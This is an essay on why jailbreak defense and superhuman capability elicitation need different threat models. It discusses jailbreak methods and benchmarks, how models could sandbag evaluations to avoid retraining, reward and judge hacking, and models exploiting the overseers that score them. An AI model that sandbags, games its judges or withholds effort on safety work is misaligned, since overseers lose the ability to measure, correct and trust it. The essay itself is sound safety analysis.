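# Why jailbreak defense and superhuman capability elicitation need different threat models

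## The two settings and what a threat model specifies

Jailbreaks and capability elicitation both concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as code for breaking into a computer. Capability elicitation means prompting, equipping or training a model to show the best performance it is capable of. It is called superhuman capability elicitation when the model is better at the task than its overseers, the people or weaker models that direct and judge its work.

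Jailbreaking and capability elicitation both involve someone trying to get an output that the model does not give at first, but their threat models differ. In computer security, a threat model specifies who may cause a failure, what they want, what access, knowledge and effort they have, and what counts as success. In a jailbreak, an outsider tries to get past a barrier that the developer built. In elicitation, the overseer is the one trying to get the output, there may be no barrier, and the overseer may not recognise the best answer when they see it.

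### Jailbreaks and safeguards

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark of attacks and defenses, write the attacker's task as a search problem. Take a target model LLM, a harmful goal G, and a judge, meaning the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a success. The attacker has to

find P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True,

where P is any sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), of any length.

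That line puts no limit on P, whereas in older research on fooling image classifiers, the attacker could usually change a picture only slightly, by a measured amount. It also leaves the meaning of "harmful" entirely to the judge. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define jailbreaks as text inputs that bypass safeguards to generate "harmful" content, and they point out that "harmful" has no formal definition.

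A safeguard is any measure that blocks harmful output. *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists four kinds for a model hosted by its developer or another trustworthy party. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Monitors watch traffic to and from the model in real time. Access rules give vetted users a more advanced or less restricted model than other users get. Maintenance means fixing holes quickly once someone finds them. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves), only safety training remains practical, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

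The gap between hosted and published models is wide in practice. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results on 1,849 prompts that asked for forbidden help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model gave such help on 44% of them. Every closed frontier model tested did so on less than 16%, and the two most resistant did so on less than 1%.

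A model that refused every request would score perfectly on such a test but be useless, so developers of safeguards also need models to answer harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. One component checks whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Chao and colleagues had earlier paired 100 harmful requests with 100 benign ones on the same topics for the same reason. For example, they paired a request for the business model of a fake charity with a request for a description of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations.

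### Why ask for more than one can do oneself

A model can often do more than its answer to a plain question shows. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's latent abilities after training, and cites research in which such techniques helped as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The evaluation organisation METR (2024) aims for a score that represents the full abilities "likely to be accessible with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". Testing the model as it stands would not be enough, partly because the people a developer worries about may prompt it better or train it further.

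An overseer may want to draw out an ability greater than their own in order to measure it. For example, a developer about to release a model needs to know whether it could carry out a serious cyberattack, even if nobody on the staff could.

The other motive is to use the ability. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* gives the examples of advice on experimental design, where feedback arrives only after the experiment has run, and of complex code and scientific analyses that are too slow or too hard for people to assess. AI safety research is also among the work that people may hand to such models. AISI expects to use AI assistance to help humans supervise other AI systems that they could not supervise unaided, and an assistant performing below its best would make every check it helped with less reliable.

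### One skill, two requests

Finding flaws in software is a skill that turns up in both settings, and it makes the difference easy to see.

Suppose a user asks a hosted model for an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do what an attacker wants. The model refuses, so the user disguises the request and gets some code back. The user can find out whether the code works by running it against a copy of the program, which requires no theory of what good exploits look like.

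The safeguard is hard to set because the request may well be legitimate. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (July 2026), a Ukrainian news report, described how commercial models refuse to analyse exploits even for researchers who have the product owner's permission. According to people in the industry, the same request could get a full answer, a trimmed one or a refusal depending on the day. The chief scientist of the security firm NCC Group said in the report that defenders want exploits because it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. Anthropic and OpenAI now run programmes that give verified researchers a model with fewer refusals. These programmes make sense only if the model already had the ability, which a jailbreak also relies on.

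Now suppose the maker of a web browser gives the same model the whole program and asks it to certify that no flaws remain. Engineers can reproduce any flaw the model reports, just as the attacker ran the exploit. But if the model reports fifty flaws and declares the list complete, no amount of testing can confirm that claim for a program of that size, although finding one more flaw would refute it.

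Something close to this happened with Firefox in 2026. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) gives the counts from Mozilla, the browser's maker. A scan with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in version 148. An early version of the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in version 150. Presumably most of those 271 were already in the code when the first scan ended, so a certificate issued at that point would have been badly wrong even though it rested on an honest, competent search.

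Bobby Holley, Mozilla's chief technology officer for Firefox, said in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". The defects are surely finite, but when the current best model stops finding new ones, nobody has a way to tell whether defenders have found them all or the model has reached the limit of what it can find.

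### What "superhuman" refers to

A model is superhuman at a task when it does the task better than the people overseeing it. The same model can therefore be superhuman at a task relative to one overseer but not another.

In that sense, the word already applied to some tasks by the spring of 2026. Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model and found that the model could identify and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic said the model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering.

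According to Mozilla in SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*, an elite human researcher could have found every one of the bugs. The official advisory credits Claude with only three of its more than 40 catalogued vulnerabilities, from which SecurityWeek infers that many of the 271 were probably of lower severity. The model's advantage over the best human was therefore the number of bugs it found, not its understanding of any single bug. That number is what matters to an overseer who must decide whether a search was complete. Compared with a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program and has no security training, the same model would also be superhuman at understanding the bugs.

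Time also matters, because a patient overseer can keep up with a model that a hurried one cannot. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, points out that a person can spend a week evaluating what an AI agent produced in five minutes. But the essay also warns that a model weaker than humans overall may beat them in narrow ways. For example, it might recognise the owner of an anonymous account from their writing style, which a safety tester in a rush would be unlikely to manage.

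### Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Overseers use three main methods to elicit a model's abilities. The first, prompting, changes only what the model reads. The overseer words the request well or breaks up the task, and often adds scaffolding. Scaffolding is software that lets the model use tools, revise its work repeatedly, or write many answers from which the overseer keeps the best.

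Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights until its outputs resemble worked examples of the task, which somebody has to supply. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it needs a grader instead of examples. The model makes attempts, the grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Mozilla's own account shows how much technique can add. Until shortly before, AI-written bug reports had been a nuisance, easy to generate and slow to check. In a passage quoted by Willison, in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla attributes the change to two causes. The models got much more capable, and Mozilla's engineers got much better at elicitation, by steering, scaling and combining the models.

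All three methods work well on the exploit, because an automatic grader can run the code and check whether it breaks in. Nobody can write a model answer for the certificate or compute its reward, and this is the more typical case. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) contrasts mathematics, where a program can match the model's output with a known solution, with most tasks, which have no such verifiable reward.

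### The parts of a threat model

Machine learning took the idea of threat models from security. Most later work builds on the version in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), in which a threat model states assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the same headings in its official taxonomy of attacks on AI, along with the stage of learning at which an attack occurs. It also treats attempts to get around misuse protections as a growing class of attack. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds the computational effort an attack requires.

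Elicitation needs a threat model even though there may be no attacker. Carlini and colleagues, who had image classifiers in mind, argue that a claim of robustness has to be falsifiable, which requires stating the conditions under which it should hold. They also note that deliberately looking for failures reveals things that random testing does not. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but an adversary who searches for one may find it quickly. The same reasoning applies to a model that performs well on almost every test and badly on the one that matters.

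The table fills in the parts for each setting, with "capabilities" split into access and effort.

| Part | Jailbreak defense | Superhuman capability elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A user who wants forbidden help | Possibly the model itself; possibly nobody, if the method is merely too weak |
| Goal | To get past the safeguards | If the model is the adversary: to look weaker than it is, or to score well without doing the task well |
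| Access | Prompts to a hosted model; the weights too, if they are public | The overseer controls prompts, tools and training; the model controls only its own outputs |
| Knowledge | What the output is for, and perhaps how the defense works | The model may know more about the task than the overseer |
| Effort | Queries, computing time and skill | The overseer's computing time, expert labour and training data, against whatever effort the model makes or withholds |
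| Test of success | The judge accepts the output as harmful help; the attacker can often try it out | The output matches the best the model can do, and usually nobody has the correct answer to compare |

In the jailbreak column, one party attacks and another defends, so the attacker's success is the defender's failure. In the elicitation column, the overseer has the defender's role but uses the attacker's tools. Training away a model's refusals is an attack when a stranger does it but ordinary preparation when an evaluator does. The last row matters most for the example, because the person who wanted an exploit could test whether the answer worked without understanding it, while the person who wanted a certificate has no such test.

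### Bounding people, bounding the model, and getting work done

AISI and METR describe elicitation as bringing out what a model can do. Redwood Research sets a harder standard, defining elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on how well a model might perform a task, and similar tasks, once it is in use. If a model writes a working exploit in testing, that proves it can do at least that much. But a developer who wants to call the model safe needs to know that it can do no more, and a score alone does not establish that.

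Redwood Research then divides the practice according to whose behaviour the bound should cover. Human-bounding elicitation covers what a human adversary could get out of the model by prompting it, retraining it or building tools around it. The developer uses a red team, a group hired to attack the system, to stand in for that adversary. Whether the bound holds depends on how the red team's labour and skill compare with the adversary's. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and its members are probably more skilled. It does not outmatch the whole open-source research community, and the developer has to repeat the evaluation as that community's methods improve.

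Generalization-bounding elicitation covers what a model might do on its own when its real working environment triggers behaviour that the test did not. Even a skilled red team may miss this behaviour, partly because the model might be sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. The developer instead builds a stand-in model that behaves at least as badly as the real one might. In one experiment the essay describes, a red team prompted untrusted models to plant backdoors (hidden means of access) in software while monitors watched. The researchers used the results to estimate conservatively how many backdoors would get through in actual use.

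Two techniques are common for this second kind. One is to prompt a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow even harmful instructions, so that a refusal is not mistaken for an inability. The other is to fine-tune the model on the specific dangerous task.

Getting trustworthy work out of a stronger model is a separate aim, even though Redwood Research says the essay's ideas also apply to extracting safety work. The methods do carry over, but overestimating the model has different consequences. A developer who overestimates how dangerous a model is will be too careful, which costs money and delays a release, but one who overestimates how good its work is will rely on something broken. AISI also notes that deliberate sabotage of research is likely to be hard to tell from incompetence. The browser's maker could train a copy of the model to plant backdoors as effectively as possible, show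 that its monitors catch every one, and still not know whether the real model's list of flaws was complete.

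## Adversaries, access and types of attack

Suppose the browser's maker learns a month later that the model's list of flaws was incomplete. This could happen without interference from anyone outside the company. The model may have searched as a human reviewer would and missed the flaws a human would miss. It may have learned in training to write lists that only look thorough, or it may have left flaws out on purpose. A jailbreak is simpler to explain, because if a hosted model writes an exploit it should have refused to write, someone asked for it.

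### Who causes the failure

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) assumes that a jailbreaker can read the model's answers and adjust the next prompt. In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary and the developer defends the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from prompt injection, where a third party tries to make the model act against its user.

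Elicitation may involve no adversary at all. Redwood Research's essay on elicitation treats models that cleverly resist training as less of a concern than "more boring failures". Models learn from human writing, and fine-tuning often uses human demonstrations, so a model may approach a task in a human way when another way would suit it better. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. An agent that copied the humans would lose that advantage. The overseer may also ask for something the model has no clear concept of, in which case neither instructions nor examples will convey exactly what is wanted.

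Training is another possible cause. Reinforcement learning also strengthens behaviour that scores well only because the judge made a mistake (reward hacking). Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics with other models as judges. In one pairing, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. The trained model had half a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and presumably was not planning to deceive anyone.

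Training finds a judge's mistakes differently from a human attacker. It can reinforce a trick only if the model already happens to produce it and the judge then accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a prediction. For each kind of bad answer, they calculate

exposure = N × p × FPR,

where N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of answers that use the trick, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of the time it accepts the trick as correct. With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge half the time earns about 2.6 undeserved rewards per step.

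To test the formula, Lyu and colleagues planted 14 such tricks in a small model at different rates, including answering with a lone bracket, and then trained the model against several judges. In the 12 main runs where training exploited a trick, the first trick to spread rapidly was always the one with the highest exposure. In just six of those runs, it was also the trick that fooled the judge most often. Without planting, the tricks were so rare (19 in 174,760 answers) that training exploited none of them within 300 steps, whereas a person who knew that the judge accepted a lone bracket would have typed one.

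Training led the model to exploit the judge only on hard problems, which it had solved about 17% of the time beforehand. On a hard problem, an undeserved reward is often the only reward in its batch, so training gives it a lot of weight. This is a bad sign for superhuman elicitation because people tend to want help most with hard tasks.

The last possible adversary is the model itself. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of sandbagging. A model might hide a dangerous ability to avoid restrictions on its release, or it might hold back effort on work that safety depends on, such as security review. The browser's list would be an example of the second kind. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) suggests a motive for each. A model might hide a dangerous skill to avoid retraining, or do poor work on monitoring tools because developers could use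 them to detect its misalignment.

Sandbagging could survive training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior the model produces, so a model that never uses its best strategies is never rewarded for them. Sandbagging is the only elicitation case in which an adversary has its own goals, and that adversary is the model being tested.

### What each side has access to

Jailbreak researchers sort attackers by how much of the model they can see. Nasr and colleagues use three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the weights and can observe the model's internal states and compute gradients, which show how an output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. An attacker with output scores cannot see the model's internal states but gets its score for every possible next token. A text-only attacker sees only the finished reply, as an ordinary chatbot user does.

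An attacker's access to a model limits which attacks they can use. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks based on gradients, logits (the model's output scores) and fine-tuning as white-box. Its black-box categories are context-based attacks, prompt rewriting and attacks in which another language model writes the prompts. These labels vary even within jailbreak research, since Nasr and colleagues count access to output scores as a kind of black-box access.

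Evaluators use similar labels for different things. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the levels of access outside evaluators might get before a model's release. The table lists these levels beside those of Nasr and colleagues.

| Level | What a jailbreak attacker gets | What an outside evaluator may get |
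|---|---|---|
| Text only, or black-box | Final replies | Replies, and possibly the model's raw reasoning, earlier training versions, a helpful-only version, or the option to switch off safety filters |
| Output scores, or grey-box | Scores for every possible next token | Scores, some internal activity, the safety filters' responses, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data |
| White-box | Weights, internal states and gradients | Full view and control of internal states and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, and direct access to the safety filters |

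An evaluator at the lowest level may therefore start with a model that does not refuse, which is what a jailbreaker spends all their effort trying to get. At the middle level, the evaluator can retrain the model, which most jailbreakers cannot do unless the weights are public or the company sells fine-tuning of its hosted model.

Retraining by attackers is a fairly new threat. Rando and colleagues note that in older research even the strongest attackers could not alter the model. Attackers can now fine-tune a language model or prune it (delete parts of the network), and they do not mind if this makes it worse at other tasks. Overseers have to be more careful, because retraining could damage the skill they are trying to measure and produce a score that understates the original model's ability.

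Retraining may also teach the model the skill being tested, a problem that a text-only jailbreaker never has. Redwood Research gives the example of training a model to misbehave only when the date 2024 appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn that, so success would be little evidence of what the model could do before the training. Developers can use different tasks for training and testing, but then a model might sandbag only on the test tasks.

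Jailbreakers have more time than outside evaluators because they can keep trying for as long as the model is on the market. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also say that evaluators given three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or rerun failed tests.

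The two settings also conflict when evaluators get generous access. An evaluator's fine-tuning data and notes on weak filters would help attackers if they leaked, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks, for example by giving evaluators a controlled interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. They suggest basic access for minor updates and the deepest access for models whose abilities have increased sharply.

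### Why jailbreaks work and why models underperform

Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Objectives compete because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. Attacks such as prefix injection and refusal suppression make refusal conflict with the model's other training. Mismatched generalization arises because a model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does. Obfuscation attacks rely on this gap by putting a request in an unusual form that the model may be able to interpret but has not been trained to refuse.

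In 2023, attacks built on these two causes succeeded against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on all 32 requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. Those models are long out of date, but Wei and colleagues also argued that scale alone would not solve the problem, because a larger model has the same conflict between objectives and may have more abilities that safety training doesn't cover. They concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

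The two causes are still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says the specific reasons for some failures are not well enough understood, and tries to refine the explanation by examining which language domains each stage of training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) found support for mismatched generalization by combining types of attack that a model could resist individually.

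Redwood Research's essay has its own, admittedly incomplete, list of reasons why even a helpful-only model might underperform in a test:

- Sandbagging, to look safer than it is.
- Harm aversion: the model still avoids dangerous tasks, despite training to be purely helpful.
- Human imitation: the model does what a person would do instead of what would work best.

How easily training can remove such a behaviour depends partly on whether it is concentrated. A behaviour is unconcentrated if, when it affects the test, it probably also appears during helpful-only training, which can then correct it. Harm aversion is probably unconcentrated, so developers can address it by including some dangerous tasks in training. Sandbagging may be highly concentrated. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. A model that sandbags only on collusion (secretly cooperating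 with other AI systems) will still do so after training if collusion is one of the test tasks.

However, a model that sandbags on only a few tasks may get odd-looking scores on them, and training is more likely to remove the habit if the model sandbags on many.

Harm aversion corresponds closely to competing objectives, since both involve a conflict between being helpful and avoiding harm. A jailbreaker shifts the balance for one conversation by wording the request cleverly, while a developer shifts it for every conversation by retraining the model. Research on removing refusals in one setting should therefore be useful in the other.

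Mismatched generalization corresponds to concentration, with the roles reversed. In both cases a behaviour survives because training never covered the inputs that bring it out, but the jailbreaker exploits this gap while the overseer tries to close it. The gaps in safety training are accidental, whereas a sandbagging model could choose where to hold back. Testing a broad sample of inputs is a reasonable way to look for accidental gaps, but it is much weaker against gaps that the model has placed where they matter most.

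A model that refuses or sandbags is withholding something it can do. A user knows when a model has refused, but an overseer who gets a mediocre answer from a sandbagging model may take it for the model's best. The two problems also need different remedies. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that training models to comply with harmful requests was not enough to bring out abilities they were hiding, although earlier work had suggested it might be.

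Human imitation and competing objectives both seem to stem from a model's tendency to write what would plausibly come next. In a jailbreak, this helps the attacker, because a model that has begun to comply will probably continue. But in elicitation it hinders the overseer, because it limits the model to what a person would have written. More human demonstrations would only strengthen this tendency.

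Some causes of elicitation failure have no counterpart in jailbreak research. Neither of Wei and colleagues' two causes involves a judge whose mistakes shape the model, as happens in reinforcement learning. Jailbreak research also has nothing like Redwood Research's worry about abilities that training cannot reach. For example, a model trained on tasks that lasted days might be able to keep learning on the job for a month. Its developers might have no practical way to train on month-long tasks, and so no way to force it to show that ability.

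### The case for a single threat model

The pairs above compare failures inside the model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (Gleave, 2023) instead examines the relationship between a model and its overseer, and makes the strongest argument for treating the two settings as one.

Gleave, of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that many plans for making a powerful AI system safe use a second system, a helper, to score or check the main one. He knows of no machine learning system that does anything non-trivial and has withstood a well-resourced attack, so the helper presumably has weaknesses too. If developers train the main system to get high scores from the helper, it can succeed by exploiting those weaknesses. The helper is then in the position of a model that someone is trying to jailbreak, with the main system as the attacker.

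High capability does not guarantee that a helper is safe from this. Gleave and his colleagues experimented with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. They trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. A judge can therefore be far better than people at a task and still lose to an opponent that trained specifically against it with less computing power.

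The risk to the helper depends on the main system's incentive and ability to exploit it. Gleave rates the risk as high when the helper supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. He rates it lower for imitation learning, where the model has little to gain from deception, and for tools that only inspect a finished model. Ability depends partly on the main system's information about the helper, which Gleave classifies using terms from attack research. The main system might have only a rough idea of what tests to expect (black-box), be able to query the helper (grey-box), or have the helper's weights and code (white-box).

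This fits actual training runs quite well. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the training signal was only whether the judge accepted each answer, much as a text-only attacker sees only the reply. Wang calculated rewards from the judge's scores for the words "Yes" and "No", which gave the training process something close to output-score access.

Gleave acknowledges that people already knew about many of the problems, such as reward hacking and models that fool the tools meant to inspect them. He sees the contribution as bringing them "under a common roof". If they are all versions of one problem, the long struggle to make machine learning systems robust to attack is evidence that each will be hard to solve. In 2023 he put the chance that researchers would solve robustness before AI transformed the world at 20%, and the chance that they never would at 35%.

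The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes a similar argument, that training pushes a model into its judge's blind spots once the model is more capable than the judge. But Wang's judges were mostly larger than the models being trained, and the models learned to exploit them anyway. They exploited better judges less deeply. In the two comparisons Wang planned in advance, the size of the gap between model and judge did not determine how quickly exploitation developed, although 12 combinations of model and judge were too few to settle the matter. Exploitation therefore does not require a superhuman model, though such a model may make it harder to notice.

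The attacker is a weaker part of the analogy. Gleave concedes that the adversary might be "a relatively stupid optimization process" such as gradient descent, the routine that adjusts a model's weights. Lyu and colleagues' results show how much this matters, since training did not exploit flaws in the judge that any human attacker could have used. If a model performs poorly because it imitates people, there is no attacker.

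#### Can fresh feedback fix the judge?

A commenter in the discussion of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* disputed that the argument applies to the most common kind of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. They then train the first model to score well with the reward model. The commenter argued that if developers keep collecting feedback during training, people will see any trick the model has found and mark it down, and the reward model will learn from the correction.

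On this view, the reward model only has to judge reasonably well the kinds of answers the model currently gives, rather than withstand every possible attack. Its weaknesses make training more expensive, because developers need more human feedback, but they do not make training fail. The commenter added that larger models seemed to need less feedback and that the method was already a commercial success.

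I think jailbreak defense and capability elicitation differ in the range of inputs they must handle. A safeguard has to handle whatever an attacker sends, including inputs nobody has thought of, while a regularly updated reward model only has to handle the answers one model produces between updates.

Gleave agreed up to a point, but he thought this could require an impractical amount of feedback, which might grow exponentially if people had to correct almost every trick separately. He also pointed out that training models against attacks, using practical amounts of computing power, had still left them vulnerable.

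*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an estimate of how much fresh feedback should help. Let d be the distance that training has moved the model from its starting point (formally, the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much its outputs have changed). With a single reward model, the true quality of the answers follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α reflects how quickly training helps at first and β how quickly exploitation eats into the gains. Now suppose that developers split the same distance into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and that α and β stay constant. Each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and adding up all k rounds gives

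R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Fresh feedback therefore adds βd log k. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from four rounds to eight helps only as much as going from one to two. The formula must eventually fail, because quality cannot rise forever. New rounds do not reduce errors that α already reflects, such as random noise in the reward model's scores.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the idea directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They put a small language model through four rounds of training, with new preference data and a new reward model each time. The language model tended to exploit the reward model less with each round, especially when they kept the data from all earlier rounds. But the gains shrank after the third round for most methods, and a little exploitation remained after the fourth with every method they tried.

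The experiment's design also favored the commenter's side. A much larger reward model replaced the human evaluators, and its judgments were correct by definition. Answers could therefore fool the smaller model that was learning to predict those judgments, but not the source of the feedback.

Wolf and colleagues also found that a model that learned early to exploit its reward model often failed to recover later. Restarting each round from the original model was more reliable but limited how far training could go. This supports a suggestion in Gleave's essay to periodically return the main system to an earlier version and continue with the improved overseer. The overseer would then only have to avoid being exploited in the same way repeatedly.

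Blocking one trick does not stop training from finding another. When Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with one trick blocked by a fixed rule, training exploited a different one each time. They had planted those other tricks, so the result does not show how many a natural model would find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes the broader claim that retraining after each discovery cannot reliably prevent unforeseen exploits.

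For tasks that people can judge, the commenter seems to have the stronger argument. Fresh feedback reduces exploitation, and the remaining errors may be tolerable. But the commenter also accepted that the model must not be able to manipulate the people giving feedback, and called that "a pretty different problem". It is the main problem in superhuman elicitation. The browser's engineers can mark down a false report, but not an omission that none of them has noticed. More rounds of their feedback could teach the model to write lists that are more convincing but no more complete.

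Fresh feedback is even less useful against sandbagging. It corrects bad answers that scored well, but nobody can reward a sandbagging model's best answer, because the model never gives it.

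## Judging success when the model knows more than the judge

Formally, a jailbreak succeeds when JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True, whether or not the output would help anyone do harm. The attack success rate is the share of forbidden requests for which an attack obtains an output the judge accepts, so every mistake the judge makes affects it.

### Mistakes about ordinary jailbreaks

Judges often err even when the material is well within human understanding. Chao and colleagues measured how often before choosing a judge for their benchmark. They collected 200 jailbreak prompts with the models' responses and asked three experts to label each pair. The experts agreed about 95% of the time, and the researchers checked the judges against their majority vote. They also chose 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones to test whether a judge was too quick to see harm.

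The crudest of the six automatic judges, which only matched strings of text, counted 64.2% of the harmless responses as successful jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a model built as a safety filter, made that mistake on only 9.0% of them but missed 60.9% of the harmful ones. The benchmark eventually used Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model, with a custom prompt. It misjudged 11.6% of the harmless responses and 5.5% of the harmful ones.

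If an attack never works but its failures resemble the harmless responses in that test, the string matcher would still give it a success rate of about 64%, and the best judge about 12%. Such false positives probably account for much of some published success rates. Chao and colleagues found that one well-known attack did worse on their benchmark than in earlier reports, which they attribute partly to a stricter judge.

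According to Rando and colleagues, a common reason for inflated scores is that many judges count any response that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. Human judges without expertise also struggle to tell whether a model's bomb-making instructions would produce a working device. They can see that the text is detailed and on the forbidden subject, but the same is true of a confident wrong answer.

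The formal condition also has a loophole. An attacker can paste in a harmful text and ask the model to repeat it, which may satisfy the judge although the attacker has learned nothing. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) closed this loophole in a study of one forbidden behaviour, helping a user make a bomb. Under its rubric, a response counted only if it was accurate, gave enough detail to act on, and added something that wasn't already in the prompt. Some of the researchers applied the rubric themselves, and at least two had to agree on borderline cases.

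They avoided an automatic judge because a developer could install the same program as a filter. The filter would block every output the judge would count as a jailbreak, which guarantees the defense a perfect score. Rando and colleagues describe a milder form of the problem, in which the filter only resembles the judge. Such a defense can score almost perfectly while harmful outputs that neither program detects still reach the user. Chao and colleagues forbid entrants from using the benchmark's official judge, to stop them from fitting their methods to it.

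### The jailbreak tax

A response can be harmful in intent and detailed but still wrong. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a model's ability survives a jailbreak. Grading real weapons instructions takes rare expertise, so they used questions with known answers, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice biology, and made models refuse to answer them. Then they jailbroke the models and graded the answers.

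They got the models to refuse in three ways. They put a prohibition in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's message, and they fine-tuned models on examples of refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing safety training and reworded sums so that adding apples became adding bombs. The strange wording might itself have confused the model, so they also wrote a version of each question about things like unicorns, and kept a bomb question only if the model could solve its unicorn version.

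The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil.

BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse. JailUtil is its accuracy under the jailbreak, counting only the questions where the jailbreak overcame the refusal. This separates the quality of the answers from the jailbreak's success rate.

The two were largely unrelated across the eight attacks. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 normally solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school problems. Under PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, it lost 91% of that accuracy, so only about 8% of its answers were right. The largest loss in any of the experiments was 92%. However, filling the prompt with examples of a compliant assistant or fine-tuning the model to stop refusing reduced its accuracy little. The model therefore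 still had the ability after refusal training, and the large losses came from the attacks themselves.

On the math problems about bombs, PAIR and a related attack got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaks lowered its accuracy by as much as 26%. A judge that checked only for refusals would have missed the drop in accuracy.

#### Stronger models lose less

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement at Anthropic with newer models and harder attacks. It tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five biology benchmarks. Most came from experienced red-teamers, and 19 disguised the request with a cipher.

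For each combination, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, because a determined attacker would do the same. In effect, this added capability elicitation to each jailbreak. No single way of asking was best in more than about 20% of cases, so testing only one would have understated what the jailbroken models could do.

They define relative degradation for jailbreak j, benchmark b and model m as

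RelDeg(j, b, m) = 1 − Acc(j, b, m) / Acc₀(b, m),

where Acc is the best accuracy under the jailbreak and Acc₀ the best accuracy without one. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, scored 64.6% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond without a jailbreak and 39.1% on average with one. Its relative degradation was therefore 1 − 39.1/64.6, or 39%.

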